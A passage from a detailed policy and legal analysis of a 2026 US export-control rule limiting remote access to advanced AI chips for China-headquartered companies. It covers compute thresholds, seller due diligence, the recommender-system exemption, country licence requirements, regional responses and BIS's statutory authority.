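|---|---|---|
| INF Tech in Jakarta, 2,304 Blackwell chips | 83 million | 7 |
| Datasection's first 15,000 Blackwell chips, mostly for Tencent | at least 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 |

The Diffusion Rule allowed each customer to buy 26.9 million TPP a year without an individual licence, more than twice the new threshold. That allowance applied to all the chips a customer received, whatever it did with them, while the new threshold applies to the access that a data centre gives to restricted companies at any one time. An operator with no such customers has no limit under § 744.24.

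Aggregate TPP measures the chips' combined speed, not the total computing they do. The quoted text sets no minimum rental period, so renting 800 H100s for a weekend exceeds the threshold and renting 700 for five years does not, although the longer rental supplies hundreds of times as much computing. Chips in shared systems are harder to count. A cloud customer might be entitled to use 1,000 chips whenever they are free but use 300 on an average day. The word "access" suggests that all 1,000 count, so a careful operator would probably cap the entitlement instead of relying on average use.

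The rule adds up a customer's access to chips across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing the chips between buildings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) summarises the definition as facilities connected by a physical or digital network so that they can work together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. If an operator provides a Chinese customer with 500 H100s in Johor and another 500 in Jakarta, and its software assigns the customer's jobs to whichever site is free, the total is 1,000, which is over the threshold.

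Most large clouds share work between sites to some extent, so their operators may have to count many data centres together. A shared owner or an ordinary internet connection does not seem to be enough to link two sites. The definition leaves many cases in between unclear, such as two sites that back up each other's data but never share a training job. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises companies to write down the method they use.

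### What a chip seller has to find out

A seller can have "knowledge" that a data centre is serving a restricted company without having proof, because the term includes awareness of a high probability. The facts the seller must know are also much simpler than under the May 2025 guidance, which depended on a weapons or military intelligence use. Under § 744.24, the seller only has to know who the customers are and how much computing power they can use, both of which are in the operator's contracts.

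In Note 3 to the section, BIS set out how sellers should get this information. The data centre checks its own customers, and the chip seller obtains enough information about those checks to be able to show it to BIS. A server maker in California that sells to an operator in Osaka therefore has to ask about the operator's customers, with whom it has no contract.

The data centre has to check ownership as well as names and addresses. Note 3 refers to "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or a Group D:5 country. According to National Law Review, BIS wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Megaspeed, for example, has an address in Singapore but began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company, so checking its address would not be enough.

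The ownership check is broader than the licence requirement it supports. A Singapore company with a Chinese investor holding 30% of its shares should show up in the check, but it is headquartered in Singapore and may have no Chinese parent. Holland & Knight thinks the note points to a wide reading of "ultimate parent" that includes control as well as ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the licence requirement itself as covering companies merely located in, or owned or controlled from, these countries, which is broader than the headquarters-based wording other firms quote. A minority Chinese stake seems to be a reason to ask further questions, but not one that automatically makes a licence necessary, unless the investor in fact controls the company.

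If a data centre operator will not or cannot provide enough information to show that it complies, Note 3 treats this as a red flag, and the seller is presumed to have knowledge of a prohibited use. The seller must then either resolve the red flag before shipping, for instance by getting the information from another source, or obtain a licence.

Under the 2025 guidance, a seller that got no answer could still ship if it found no sign of weapons or military intelligence work. Now a seller that gets no answer is presumed to need a licence.

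Datasection would not name the customer behind its Tokyo intermediary. If it withheld the name from a chip supplier today, the rule would require the supplier to presume that the data centre was serving a restricted company above the threshold. Datasection could still keep the name from the public, but it would have to tell its supplier enough to avoid that presumption, and the supplier would have to be ready to pass the information on to BIS.

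A seller that ships without a licence must also tell the buyer that a later change to the prohibited use will need BIS's authorisation, and that the buyer must follow BIS's guidance on customer checks. Katten says this notice must be in writing. A buyer that later rents the chips to a Chinese company will then find it hard to argue that it did not know about the rule.

BIS can also require a licence when the seller does not know that its items may end up in a prohibited data centre. According to National Law Review, the agency may inform a company that particular items pose an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to, such a data centre, and the company then needs a licence for them. Officials who have intelligence about a customer can therefore stop a sale without having to show that the seller should have known about the risk.

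Operators will have to change their contracts to meet these demands. Katten recommends that they prohibit resale to restricted companies, reserve the right to audit, suspend or end the service, and ask customers to state what they will use the chips for. Many existing contracts lack such clauses, and a customer with a five-year lease has little reason to accept new ones unless the operator offers something in return.

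### A transfer in which nothing moves

Checks at the time of sale would not have closed the gap on their own, because an operator could buy chips for German or Japanese customers, answer every question truthfully, and sign up a Chinese company a year later. BIS therefore treated the later change as a transfer (in-country).

A change in an item's end use counts as a transfer, even if the item stays with the same company. Under section 744.24, supplying more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for restricted companies is an end use prohibited without a licence. BIS considers it a transfer when an operator starts using its chips this way, because their use changes "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" (quoted by WilmerHale).

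The Malaysian company with 1,000 H100s (about 15.8 million TPP in total) would therefore need a licence to lease them to a company in Beijing today, even though the chips would stay in the same racks under the same operator.

Four kinds of event can take an operator over the threshold:

- It signs a lease with a restricted company.
- A restricted company that is already a customer rents more chips.
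- A Chinese company buys one of its existing customers.
- It connects two sites that it used to run separately.

An operator would normally notice a new lease or a larger order, but it could easily miss a change in a customer's ownership, and its engineers might link two data centres without asking a lawyer. So it has to repeat its checks during the lease, not only at the start.

The duty falls on whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or another party, even if that party had no part in the original sale. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the prohibition applies to whoever possesses the equipment. For example, it would still apply to a bank that took over a bankrupt operator's servers and wanted to rent them to Tencent, even if the bank had never bought chips from Nvidia. If one company owns the chips, another runs them and a third sells the access, they will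 have to agree which of them applies for the licence.

WilmerHale calls the rule a significant exception, for AI-related uses, to BIS's 2009 letter. BIS reasoned in that letter that a provider of computing power ships nothing to its user. It now looks instead at what the provider does with its own chips.

### Customers who train models for somebody else

A restricted company might avoid renting chips by paying a permitted company to train its model. BIS tried to prevent this with the words "to or for". It states in the preamble, which explains the legal text that follows, that the licence requirement also applies when the data centre's customer is not a restricted company but is training models for one, "participating in the training" of models for one, or providing models to one.

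The simplest case the rule covers is training on behalf of a restricted company. If a developer in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s and uses them all to train a model for ByteDance, ByteDance benefits as much as if it had rented the chips itself. Without this provision, almost any Chinese company could get around the rule by using an intermediary.

Providing models is a much broader category, because a developer may have trained its model for its own purposes and only later sold it to a restricted company. Suppose a French company trains a model on 5,000 H100s and licenses it to 200 customers, one of which is a Chinese carmaker's subsidiary in Hungary. The 5,000 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 79 million, but hardly any of that computing was for the carmaker. If one restricted customer is enough to make the whole cluster count, the data centre needs a licence because of a very small sale.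 If only the carmaker's share counts, somebody has to work out how much of the model's training to attribute to one customer. The quoted wording covers this sale, though BIS probably did not have it in mind.

The chip seller asks the data centre about its customers, and under the provision the data centre also needs to know what those customers do for their own customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centres to amend their contracts with customers, and those customers to amend their terms with the companies they supply. A data centre usually cannot see what its customers are computing, let alone who buys the results, so it will depend heavily on what its customers tell it.

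### Two Chinese customers in one Thai data centre

The example of an operator in Thailand shows how the rule's parts work together. The operator has 2,000 H100s, which arrived lawfully in 2025. It rents 500 to one Chinese company, Firm A, and 400 to an unrelated Chinese company, Firm B, under leases that began before November 2026. It rents the other 1,100 to Thai and Japanese companies.

The chips are on the control list, Thailand is a foreign country, and both firms have their headquarters in China. The operator knows all this from its contracts. Whether it needs a licence under § 744.24 therefore depends on the threshold:

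| Situation | H100s that count | Aggregate TPP | Above 12 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A alone | 500 | 7.9 million | No |
| Firm B alone | 400 | 6.3 million | No |
| Firms A and B together | 900 | 14.2 million | Yes |
| Firm A rents 300 more | 800 | 12.7 million | Yes |
| Firm A also has 300 at a linked site in Malaysia | 800 | 12.7 million | Yes |
| A Singapore developer rents 400 to train a model for Firm A | 900 | 14.2 million | Yes, according to the preamble |

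If the operator counts each firm separately, it does not have to do anything for now and could rent up to 757 H100s to each. If it has to add the firms' chips together, it is already 143 chips over the threshold and has to take those back, stop serving one of the firms, or get a licence.

The rule does not make clear whether to count each company's access separately or add it all together, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out. The section refers to access "to or for companies", which suggests one total for all of them, but a plural in a legal text often covers the singular too. The Bureau of Industry and Security also uses both forms in its preamble, describing access for "an entity" with its headquarters in a restricted country and then referring to "companies" three sentences later.

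The rule's purpose also leaves open whether to count different customers' chips together. BIS writes that it wants to keep chips from being used "at a computing power level" that can train or run advanced models. Two unrelated firms with 500 and 400 H100s cannot combine them for one training run unless they cooperate, which favours counting them separately. But separate counting would make evasion easy. The operator could rent all 2,000 chips to three Chinese companies, no more than 667 to each, and need no licence under this section. BIS's older end-use rule might apply if one company used more than half the data centre's capacity, but none would in this case.

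A data centre that rents one eight-chip server to each of 100 small Chinese companies supplies 800 H100s in total, or about 12.7 million TPP. Because the rule adds customers together, the data centre would need a licence, although none of these companies could train a large model on eight chips.

Law firms have given different advice. Katten recommends tracking the computing power allocated to each customer group, which is consistent with counting each group separately if companies with the same parent form one group. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes that companies will need a way to measure aggregate TPP "across their entire customer base". Counting all customers together seems the slightly better reading because it follows the plural in the legal text and is much harder to evade. It is also safer for an operator that wants to keep buying Nvidia chips. BIS could settle the question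 in the final rule.

The remaining rows of the table do not depend on that answer. If Firm A wants 300 more chips in March 2027, the operator needs a licence before it switches on access. If the operator finds out that the Singapore developer is working for Firm A, it has to count the developer's chips towards Firm A's total. If Firms A and B have the same parent company, counting them separately would be hard to defend.

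Next, the operator orders 64 more H100s. Thailand is one of the five countries covered by the separate shipment licence, so the seller will probably need a licence whatever the operator says about its customers. If the operator were in Japan, where that requirement does not apply, the need for a licence would depend on those answers. If it refused to discuss Firms A and B, the seller would be presumed to know of a prohibited use. If it disclosed both leases, the seller would have to choose between the two ways of counting, at its own legal risk.

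### The dates, and what happens to existing leases

The BIS announcement is dated 15 November 2026, but most law firms give the release date as 16 November. The dates that matter legally run from publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 19 December 2026 | Last day to complete qualifying shipments that were already on their way on 19 November |
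| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that already supplied large amounts of computing power to restricted companies must hold a licence to continue |

Some press reports put the effective date 90 days too late, probably because they confused it with the February deadline, which applies only to services already running when BIS published the rule. An operator that signed its first large Chinese lease on 20 November needed a licence immediately. So did a seller shipping chips for such a lease, unless the chips were already in transit.

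Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the comment deadline as 18 January, while Morrison Foerster gives 19 January. Sixty days from publication is 18 January, but that is Martin Luther King Jr. Day, a federal holiday, which would move the deadline to the next day.

BIS gave existing leases only 90 days, whereas Nvidia had exempted them from its own limit on Chinese customers. Under paragraph (b)(3) of § 744.24, a data centre that was already supplying a "significant volume of compute power" to restricted companies must obtain a licence within that time to continue, or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that the data centre must have the licence by 17 February, not just have applied for it.

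BIS's regulations generally allow officials up to 90 days to decide a licence application or refer it to the President, so even an operator that applied on the first day might have no answer by the deadline. Before applying, it also has to find out who owns its customers. Tencent's leases from Datasection in Japan and Australia, ByteDance's H100 servers in Malaysia and INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta would all appear to need licences if they were still running on the day of publication.

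BIS did not define "significant volume" in this provision. WilmerHale thinks the agency seems to have the 12 million threshold in mind, and it is hard to see what else an operator could use. The firm also notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. A lease that has run unchanged since before 19 November involves no new shipment and no later change of use, so it is unclear what illegal act the operator would commit by letting it continue.

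The phrase "future export restrictions" suggests that BIS would respond by cutting off the operator's supply of new chips. It could send individual notices to sellers or add the operator to the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed. Losing that supply would seriously threaten a growing cloud company, which needs each new generation of Nvidia's chips to stay competitive, but it would matter less to a company that built one data centre for one Chinese customer and plans to close it when the lease ends.

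Judging by law-firm commentary, BIS clarified none of this in the first two weeks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still listed the meaning of "significant volume" and the treatment of separate customers as open questions on 27 November, and Jones Day's summary of 1 December mentions no correction, further guidance or first licence. Operators with Chinese customers therefore had to start applying for licences before they knew exactly which leases needed them.

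## How do the rules try to keep lawful trade open, and who bears the cost?

Most rented computing has nothing to do with weapons or spying, and the US government wants other countries to keep using American chips. A regulator can allow ordinary business in four ways: by exempting small rentals, exempting harmless uses, exempting suppliers or customers from trusted countries, or requiring a licence and granting it in harmless cases. The 2026 rule uses all four, with uneven results. For example, a Chinese online shop can rent several hundred H100s that are already in Thailand, possibly without anyone needing a licence, while a Thai university probably needs one to buy a single H100 server.

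### Small rentals

The threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 757 H100s, spares companies with modest needs. A hospital in Chengdu might rent 16 chips to analyse scans. The data centre would not need a licence as long as its restricted customers stay below the limit. It would still have to find out who owns its customers, so even exempt business involves some paperwork.

The exemption also lets through customers who divide their orders. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, for a total of about 111 million TPP, nine times the threshold. It could hardly train one large model on machines spread across ten operators, but it could run ten experiments at once or serve many users. None of the operators would need a licence if they had no other restricted customers, and none could easily learn about the other nine.

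Small purchases get no comparable exemption in the five countries where BIS now requires a licence for shipments. The AI Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance of about 1,700 H100s is gone, and most licence exceptions do not apply to the new requirement, according to National Law Review. Compared with the Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had called too bureaucratic, a small, lawful buyer now has more freedom in Warsaw but less in Bangkok.

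### Ranking videos and training models

BIS exempts only one use from the restriction on renting, the "commercial recommender system", which is software that chooses which product an online shop displays or which video comes next in a feed. Holland & Knight quote the definition, which covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to sort, screen or recommend the goods, services or content a business offers its users. The tools must base their suggestions on user behaviour, past transactions or the attributes of the items. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains.

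The exemption has no size limit, so a Chinese video platform could rent 10,000 chips abroad for its feed without a licence. However, the company supplying the chips must report the arrangement to BIS online, a duty that Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) also stresses. BIS therefore gets a record of who claims the exemption but does not approve claims in advance.

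Many social media companies do both exempt and non-exempt work. Suppose one with its headquarters in Beijing rents 1,000 H100s in Osaka, using 900 to rank videos and 100 to train a language model. The language model generates text, so its chips cannot be exempt. What happens to the other 900 depends on how BIS applies the word "only":

| Reading of the exemption | Chips that count | Aggregate TPP | Licence needed? |
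|---|---|---|---|
| BIS looks at each system separately | 100 | 1.6 million | No |
| All the access must be for recommendation | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Yes |

WilmerHale describes the exemption as applying when the data centre provides computing power only for a recommender system, which favours the stricter reading. A cautious company would train its language model in a separate data centre with no link to the first. If the company used 800 of the chips for the language model, it would need a licence under either reading.

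The distinction is harder to apply when one system does both jobs. A video platform may use a language model to read captions and comments before it ranks the videos. If the platform adapted a general-purpose model for this, it would struggle to show that the model was exclusively designed for ranking. An app that explains each suggestion in a sentence also generates text, so a literal reading of the definition would exclude it because of a feature with no military value.

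The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says recommender systems do not pose the same national security threat as other AI. That is plausible for weapons design but less obvious for propaganda, since BIS itself lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers the rule is meant to prevent. Congress passed a law in 2024 to make ByteDance give up TikTok's American business, partly because members feared that Beijing could influence what the app recommended. A more practical risk is that a customer could switch exempt chips to training without the operator noticing.

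The exemption also helps fewer companies than press reports suggest. The Straits Times names Sea Limited and TikTok's local operations as likely beneficiaries. But Sea, which owns the online shop Shopee, has its headquarters in Singapore, so it can rent chips without the exemption. The exemption also doesn't help Sea buy chips for its own data centre in Singapore, because shipments need a licence regardless of use. TikTok's parent cannot use the exemption to buy chips either, because the 2023 headquarters test still applies.

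Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists the details of the exemption among the questions that BIS has yet to settle. One is whether the exemption covers leases that began before November. The preamble mentions it right after the 90-day deadline for existing services, so BIS probably meant it to cover them too. But whoever supplies the chips must file the report, and an old lease involves no new supply.

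### A licence for five countries

Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement also covers transfers within each country, so one Malaysian company needs a licence to sell such servers to another. Legal 500 counts about 45 countries, before any exclusions, where suppliers now need a licence for every buyer. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

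BIS reviews these applications case by case. It considers US national security and foreign policy, the quality of export controls in the buyer's country, and how well that country works with BIS on enforcement. The last two have little to do with the buyer. Maria Monica Wihardja of the ISEAS-Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, told CNA that Singapore and Malaysia have laws for controlling strategic goods, whereas Thailand has not fully implemented its system. Indonesia relies on scattered customs and trade laws. An honest Indonesian telecoms company may therefore find it harder to get approval than an equally honest one in Singapore.

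This puts pressure on governments to improve their laws. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a worse status in the US export control system.

Licences also give BIS a new way to control renting in these countries. If BIS bars Chinese customers as a condition of its licences for Malaysia, as it usually did in the Middle East, Malaysian operators will not be able to rent any newly licensed chips to Chinese companies. The 12 million threshold would then matter mainly for chips already installed and those that arrive without a licence.

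American companies account for most of the shipments that need none. The requirement does not apply if the ultimate consignee (the company that finally receives the chips) or the end user has its headquarters in the United States, or has an ultimate parent there. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence. In return, the supplier has to send BIS a monthly report, which according to National Law Review must give:

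- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock number, control list entry and TPP
- the quantity and the date.

Each report is due on the first business day of the following month, so a supplier may have to report a shipment the day after making it. BIS will learn from the reports how many chips each American operator has received in each country, but not who rents the chips, unless it counts cloud customers as end users.

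According to the law firms' summaries, the exclusion covers a company headquartered in the United States even if its ultimate parent is elsewhere. A Malaysian group might therefore qualify by setting up a genuine headquarters for its cloud business in Texas and buying the chips through it. BIS would see the parent's name in the monthly report. If the parent were Chinese, the company would still need a licence under the 2023 headquarters test.

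### Why the United Arab Emirates is different

Lawyers' accounts of the treatment of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) seem to conflict. Holland & Knight lists the UAE with the five countries as having a new licence requirement, while Legal 500 says the rule preserves its favourable treatment. An earlier rule, from July 2026, explains the difference.

That rule moved the UAE out of two restrictive country groups and into Group A:5, alongside NATO members and other allies. The UAE is the only member of the group that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026). Its government and approved companies could now receive AI chips without individual licences. The approved companies include the Emirati companies G42, Core42 and MGX and American ones such as Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI, according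 to Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*.

In November, BIS replaced the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement with one for particular country groups. The UAE had just left those groups, so BIS had to name it separately to keep any requirement there. Three rules now apply:

- Chips can go to the UAE without a licence if the ultimate consignee and all end users are on BIS's approved list.
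- Other shipments need a licence, which BIS presumes it will approve.
- The restriction on renting applies to everyone, so G42 needs a licence before it gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP.

The UAE is therefore better placed than Singapore, for which BIS has neither a presumption of approval nor a list of approved local companies. In the July rule, BIS justified the UAE's treatment by citing decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's role in the recent war there, its commitment to preventing diversion, and its investments in the United States, which BIS valued at more than $1 trillion. Singapore can also commit to preventing diversion, but it has not yet negotiated a similar deal.

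### Does the rule favour American cloud companies?

The Straits Times describes the result in Singapore as a "two-tier operating environment", with strict licensing for local operators and an exemption for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The charge is accurate for buying chips but not for renting them out. The following operators each want 1,000 H100s, which is enough to exceed the rental threshold:

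| Operator and site | Licence to receive the chips? | Licence to rent them all to a Chinese company? |
|---|---|---|
| American company in Malaysia | No, but the supplier reports monthly | Yes |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes, case by case | Yes |
| Approved Emirati company in the UAE | No, if all end users are approved too | Yes |
| Other Emirati company in the UAE | Yes, with a presumption of approval | Yes |
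| Japanese company in Japan | No | Yes |
| American company in the United States | No | No |

Oracle would need a licence to keep supplying ByteDance on a large scale in Malaysia, just as Aolani would.

American operators still have a valuable advantage in buying chips. They can install new chips as soon as Nvidia delivers them, while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence from BIS. Chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, and a customer who needs computing power in March will not wait until June for a local supplier. American companies can also try to keep Chinese customers by moving them to data centres in the United States, where no licence is needed. Few South-East Asian operators have data centres there.

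Supporters of such a preference usually argue that American companies are easier to supervise. The US government can demand their records and prosecute their managers, and a large cloud provider would risk its government contracts by helping to smuggle chips. Investigating a company abroad takes much longer, and the Megaspeed investigation, which began in 2024, remains unresolved.

However, a company that is easy to supervise may still accept Chinese customers. Oracle was reportedly ready to lease Tencent about 100,000 chips in South-East Asia until US officials objected. BIS also does not vet companies before they use the exclusion, so a cloud start-up founded in California last month gets the same treatment as Microsoft, while a long-established telecoms company in Singapore has to apply for each licence. The supervision argument justifies some preference for American companies, but it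 would be more convincing if other operators could earn the same treatment by accepting equivalent checks. The approved list for the UAE shows that BIS can set up such a system.

### What individual licences leave to officials

An individual licence is the most flexible way to permit harmless business. Officials could allow a Chinese carmaker to rent 2,000 chips for crash simulations and refuse the same number to a supplier of the Chinese armed forces, whereas any general threshold would treat the two alike. But officials can misjudge a customer, especially if they rely mainly on its own statements, and even successful applicants have to wait.

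BIS has not explained what it will consider when it reviews applications for rental licences, according to Legal 500. It has also not said what happens to a data centre that applies in time but has no licence when the 90 days run out. Operators therefore can't tell a Chinese customer how likely a licence is or what conditions it would carry.

Politics may decide many of these cases. The Straits Times reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick disagree about China's access to advanced chips. President Trump confirmed the disagreement on 16 November. He also defended Lutnick over the delay in blacklisting Megaspeed, saying that acting sooner could have caused "a blowup with China". BIS is part of Lutnick's department, but its announcement names the Treasury and the National Security Council as the rule's authors. Applicants' chances may therefore depend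 on which side prevails and on US relations with China at the time.

Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, told CNA that the rule could give Trump new leverage in his talks with President Xi Jinping. Case-by-case review suits that purpose because the government can approve more or fewer licences without changing the rule. That discretion is a serious drawback for a company signing a five-year lease.

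### Who bears the cost?

Operators in South-East Asia with many Chinese customers are the most exposed, because they need one licence for new chips and another to keep serving those customers on a large scale. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser based in Singapore, expects new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months. Financing is a more immediate problem, because lenders want to know when the chips will arrive before they pay for the building. Hendrichs said some data centre deals in Malaysia were already on hold before BIS announced the rule.

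Hendrichs also expects difficulties for telecoms companies, research institutes and government AI projects that want to own their chips. Many of them have no Chinese customers. They can still rent from an American cloud provider, so the region will not lose access to AI, but less of the computing will run on locally owned machines.

Malaysia has the most to lose from the restrictions in South-East Asia, according to the Malaysian bank CIMB. In the bank's worst case, they would take 0.19 percentage points off the country's economic growth in 2027. This scenario assumes that data centre operations are disrupted for six months and that developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports.

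The effect is small for such a large industry. Data centres and cloud services made up RM123.5 billion, or about 35%, of the RM350.4 billion of investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. But approved projects take years to build, and much of the money goes on imported servers, which add nothing to Malaysia's output when a company buys them. A finished data centre also employs few people. CIMB's estimate covers only one year and assumes delays, so it does not include the loss if Chinese customers leave for good and developers cancel projects they have not started. That is a real possibility, because Chinese companies had reserved much of the region's new capacity.

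In late 2024, Nvidia billed about 22% of its quarterly revenue to customers in Singapore. The Singapore government said in February 2025 that products delivered there accounted for about 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Companies often buy through offices in Singapore for data centres elsewhere.

Whether a shipment needs the new licence depends on where the chips go, so a Singapore office can still order servers for direct delivery from Taiwan to Germany without one. A trader that brings the servers into Singapore and then ships them on will usually need a licence. Hendrichs lists these traders and the companies that assemble systems in Singapore among those most affected. He thinks Singapore's standing as a trusted hub matters more to the country than the volume of chips.

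**Israeli chip designers.** The rule also affects companies that neither rent out chips nor serve Chinese customers. Chip factories now need a licence to hand over certain advanced AI chips unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer. Holland & Knight warn that designers headquartered outside a group of favoured countries cannot become "authorized". Israel is not in that group, so Israeli designers face immediate disruption unless they already have BIS's approval. The UAE joined Group A:5 in July, so its designers seem to be eligible for authorisation.

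Nvidia expects to lose little, at least for now, because so many other customers are waiting. If it is right, chips that a Malaysian operator can't receive will go to another buyer. The operator loses the business, and its Chinese customers have to find other computing power, probably at a higher price or on slower Chinese chips.

### How governments and companies responded

None of the four South-East Asian governments has openly defied the rule. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said on 25 November that the country would comply and was discussing the matter with Washington. He played down the effects, arguing that mostly Western companies run Malaysia's large data centres, mainly for their own needs. If so, the exclusion for American companies protects much of the industry. But he left out the many smaller operators that bought chips for Chinese customers.

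Since July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry has required a permit to export American high-performance AI chips or to send them through Malaysia to another country. Anyone who suspects that an unlisted item will be misused must also notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting it. These rules address smuggling, but they do not stop a data centre in Johor from renting its chips to a company in Beijing, because the chips never leave Malaysia.

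In November 2026 the trade ministry was checking with customs officials whether imported chips had been re-exported, and whether this had been done legally, according to Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026). The government also promised to tell data centre operators not to host or serve companies BIS had just blacklisted. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, which gives it strong reasons to stay on good terms with Washington, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

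Singapore's ministries said they did not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' export controls. They are asking Washington for "trusted access" for Singapore companies, which might resemble what the UAE obtained. Singapore's home affairs ministry also complains that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigation into server purchases, despite repeated requests. The complaint is awkward for Washington because BIS will judge licence applications partly by how well Singapore cooperates on enforcement.

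Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was prepared for the rule and would examine data centres more closely, because it did not want to become a route for American chips going to China. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect them. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request and found server racks without GPUs, which suggested the chips had never been installed there. The reason for including Brazil is less clear, because the best-documented rentals and smuggling cases all ran through Asia.

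Data centre companies have mostly been cautious in public. Serene Nah, who runs the American company Digital Realty's Asia-Pacific business, stressed that the rule was still interim. Digital Realty mainly rents out space and electricity, so its being American may not help its tenants. A Malaysian tenant that buys chips for its own use would still need a licence, even in an American-owned building.

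Beijing has not announced the countermeasures it promised. It could gain from the rule if operators in the region turned to Chinese chips, as The Straits Times suggests some might, but Chinese manufacturers have few to export for now. A Malaysian operator that cannot get Nvidia chips is therefore more likely to wait for a licence, or to lease its building to an American company that needs no licence.

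## Does the US government have the legal power to license computing as a service?

Congress wrote ECRA to control items that move or change hands. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the statute lets the President control the "export, re-export, and in-country transfer" of commodities, software and technology. The President has delegated that power to BIS. Renting out a chip does not move it, so to restrict rentals BIS had to connect them to one of those three activities or ask Congress for power over a fourth, and it has done both.

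ECRA contains one power over services. It lets the President control what "US persons" (American citizens, residents and companies) do anywhere in the world, even if no item moves. But this power covers only a short list of activities, mainly work on missiles and on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and support for foreign military and intelligence services. That helps explain why BIS limited its May 2025 guidance to weapons and military intelligence. It also counts against a general power over cloud computing, because Congress wrote a provision on services and kept it narrow. The power does not cover a foreign operator such as Datasection, which is not a US person.

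### A new use as a transfer

The first legal basis BIS could use is § 744.24, which attaches the restriction to the chip. BIS's power over new shipments is hardly in doubt, since sending a chip to a foreign data centre is an export or reexport and BIS has long based licence requirements on what the buyer will do with an item. Its power is less clear when a chip arrived lawfully and the operator later rents it to a Chinese company, a change that BIS calls a transfer (in-country).

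ECRA's wording helps BIS. Like the EAR, the statute counts a change in an item's end use as a transfer, so the chip does not have to change hands. It also covers transfers by foreign persons, which gives BIS an answer to a Malaysian operator that says American law does not apply to it.

An operator could still argue that a new customer is not a new end use. A hotel is used as a hotel whoever the guests are, and a data centre rents out computing power whether its customer is in Osaka or Beijing. On this view, the chips' use has not changed and their only user is the operator. BIS could reply that whether a use is harmful often depends on the customer. If a factory switches from making car parts for one client to making missile parts for another, its machine tools have a new end use even though they have not moved. BIS seems to have the stronger argument, mainly because of the statutory definition.

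WilmerHale is more doubtful. The firm thinks BIS appears to be regulating both chip exports and a service that foreign companies provide, and finds it unclear whether ECRA supports every part of the rule.

BIS's legal power is most doubtful for leases that have run unchanged since before 19 November 2026, because BIS would struggle to identify a transfer the operator had made.

### Were the chips shipped "for" a Chinese company?

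BIS's second route runs through its 2023 headquarters test, now in § 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR. That provision covers advanced chips supplied "for an entity" that is a restricted company. In the preamble to the 2026 rule, BIS states that this control "is not, and has never been limited" to chips on their way to such a company as consignee or end user, as Holland & Knight quote it. BIS interprets "for" to include "on behalf of" and gives two examples:

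- the restricted company was the purchaser, directly or indirectly
- the restricted company was the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre's computing capacity, which BIS defines as using more than 50 percent of total compute.

The first example might cover a customer that finances an operator's chips by paying rent in advance. Press reports did not rule out such an arrangement between ByteDance and Aolani. The second example would cover many leases in which an operator built a cluster for one Chinese customer.

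National Law Review calls this reading retroactive. BIS published the 50 percent test in November 2026 but treats it as part of the law since November 2023. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an agency generally cannot make retroactive rules unless Congress has expressly allowed it. BIS presents the test as a clarification, and an agency that explains what an existing rule always meant is, at least in theory, not making a new rule.

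BIS advises companies to report their own violations of the requirement in a voluntary self-disclosure. Under ECRA, the maximum civil penalty is normally twice the value of the transaction, so a $60 million sale of servers could cost the seller $120 million. BIS's guidelines roughly halve the starting figure for the penalty if the company discloses the violation voluntarily.

Disclosure also has a drawback. Once a company knows that an item was shipped unlawfully, the EAR forbid it to use, resell or service that item without permission. A server maker that reports an old sale may therefore have to stop repairing machines in a working data centre. If it stays silent, the government has five years from the violation to bring a case, so the deadline for the earliest sales under the 2023 test is late 2028.

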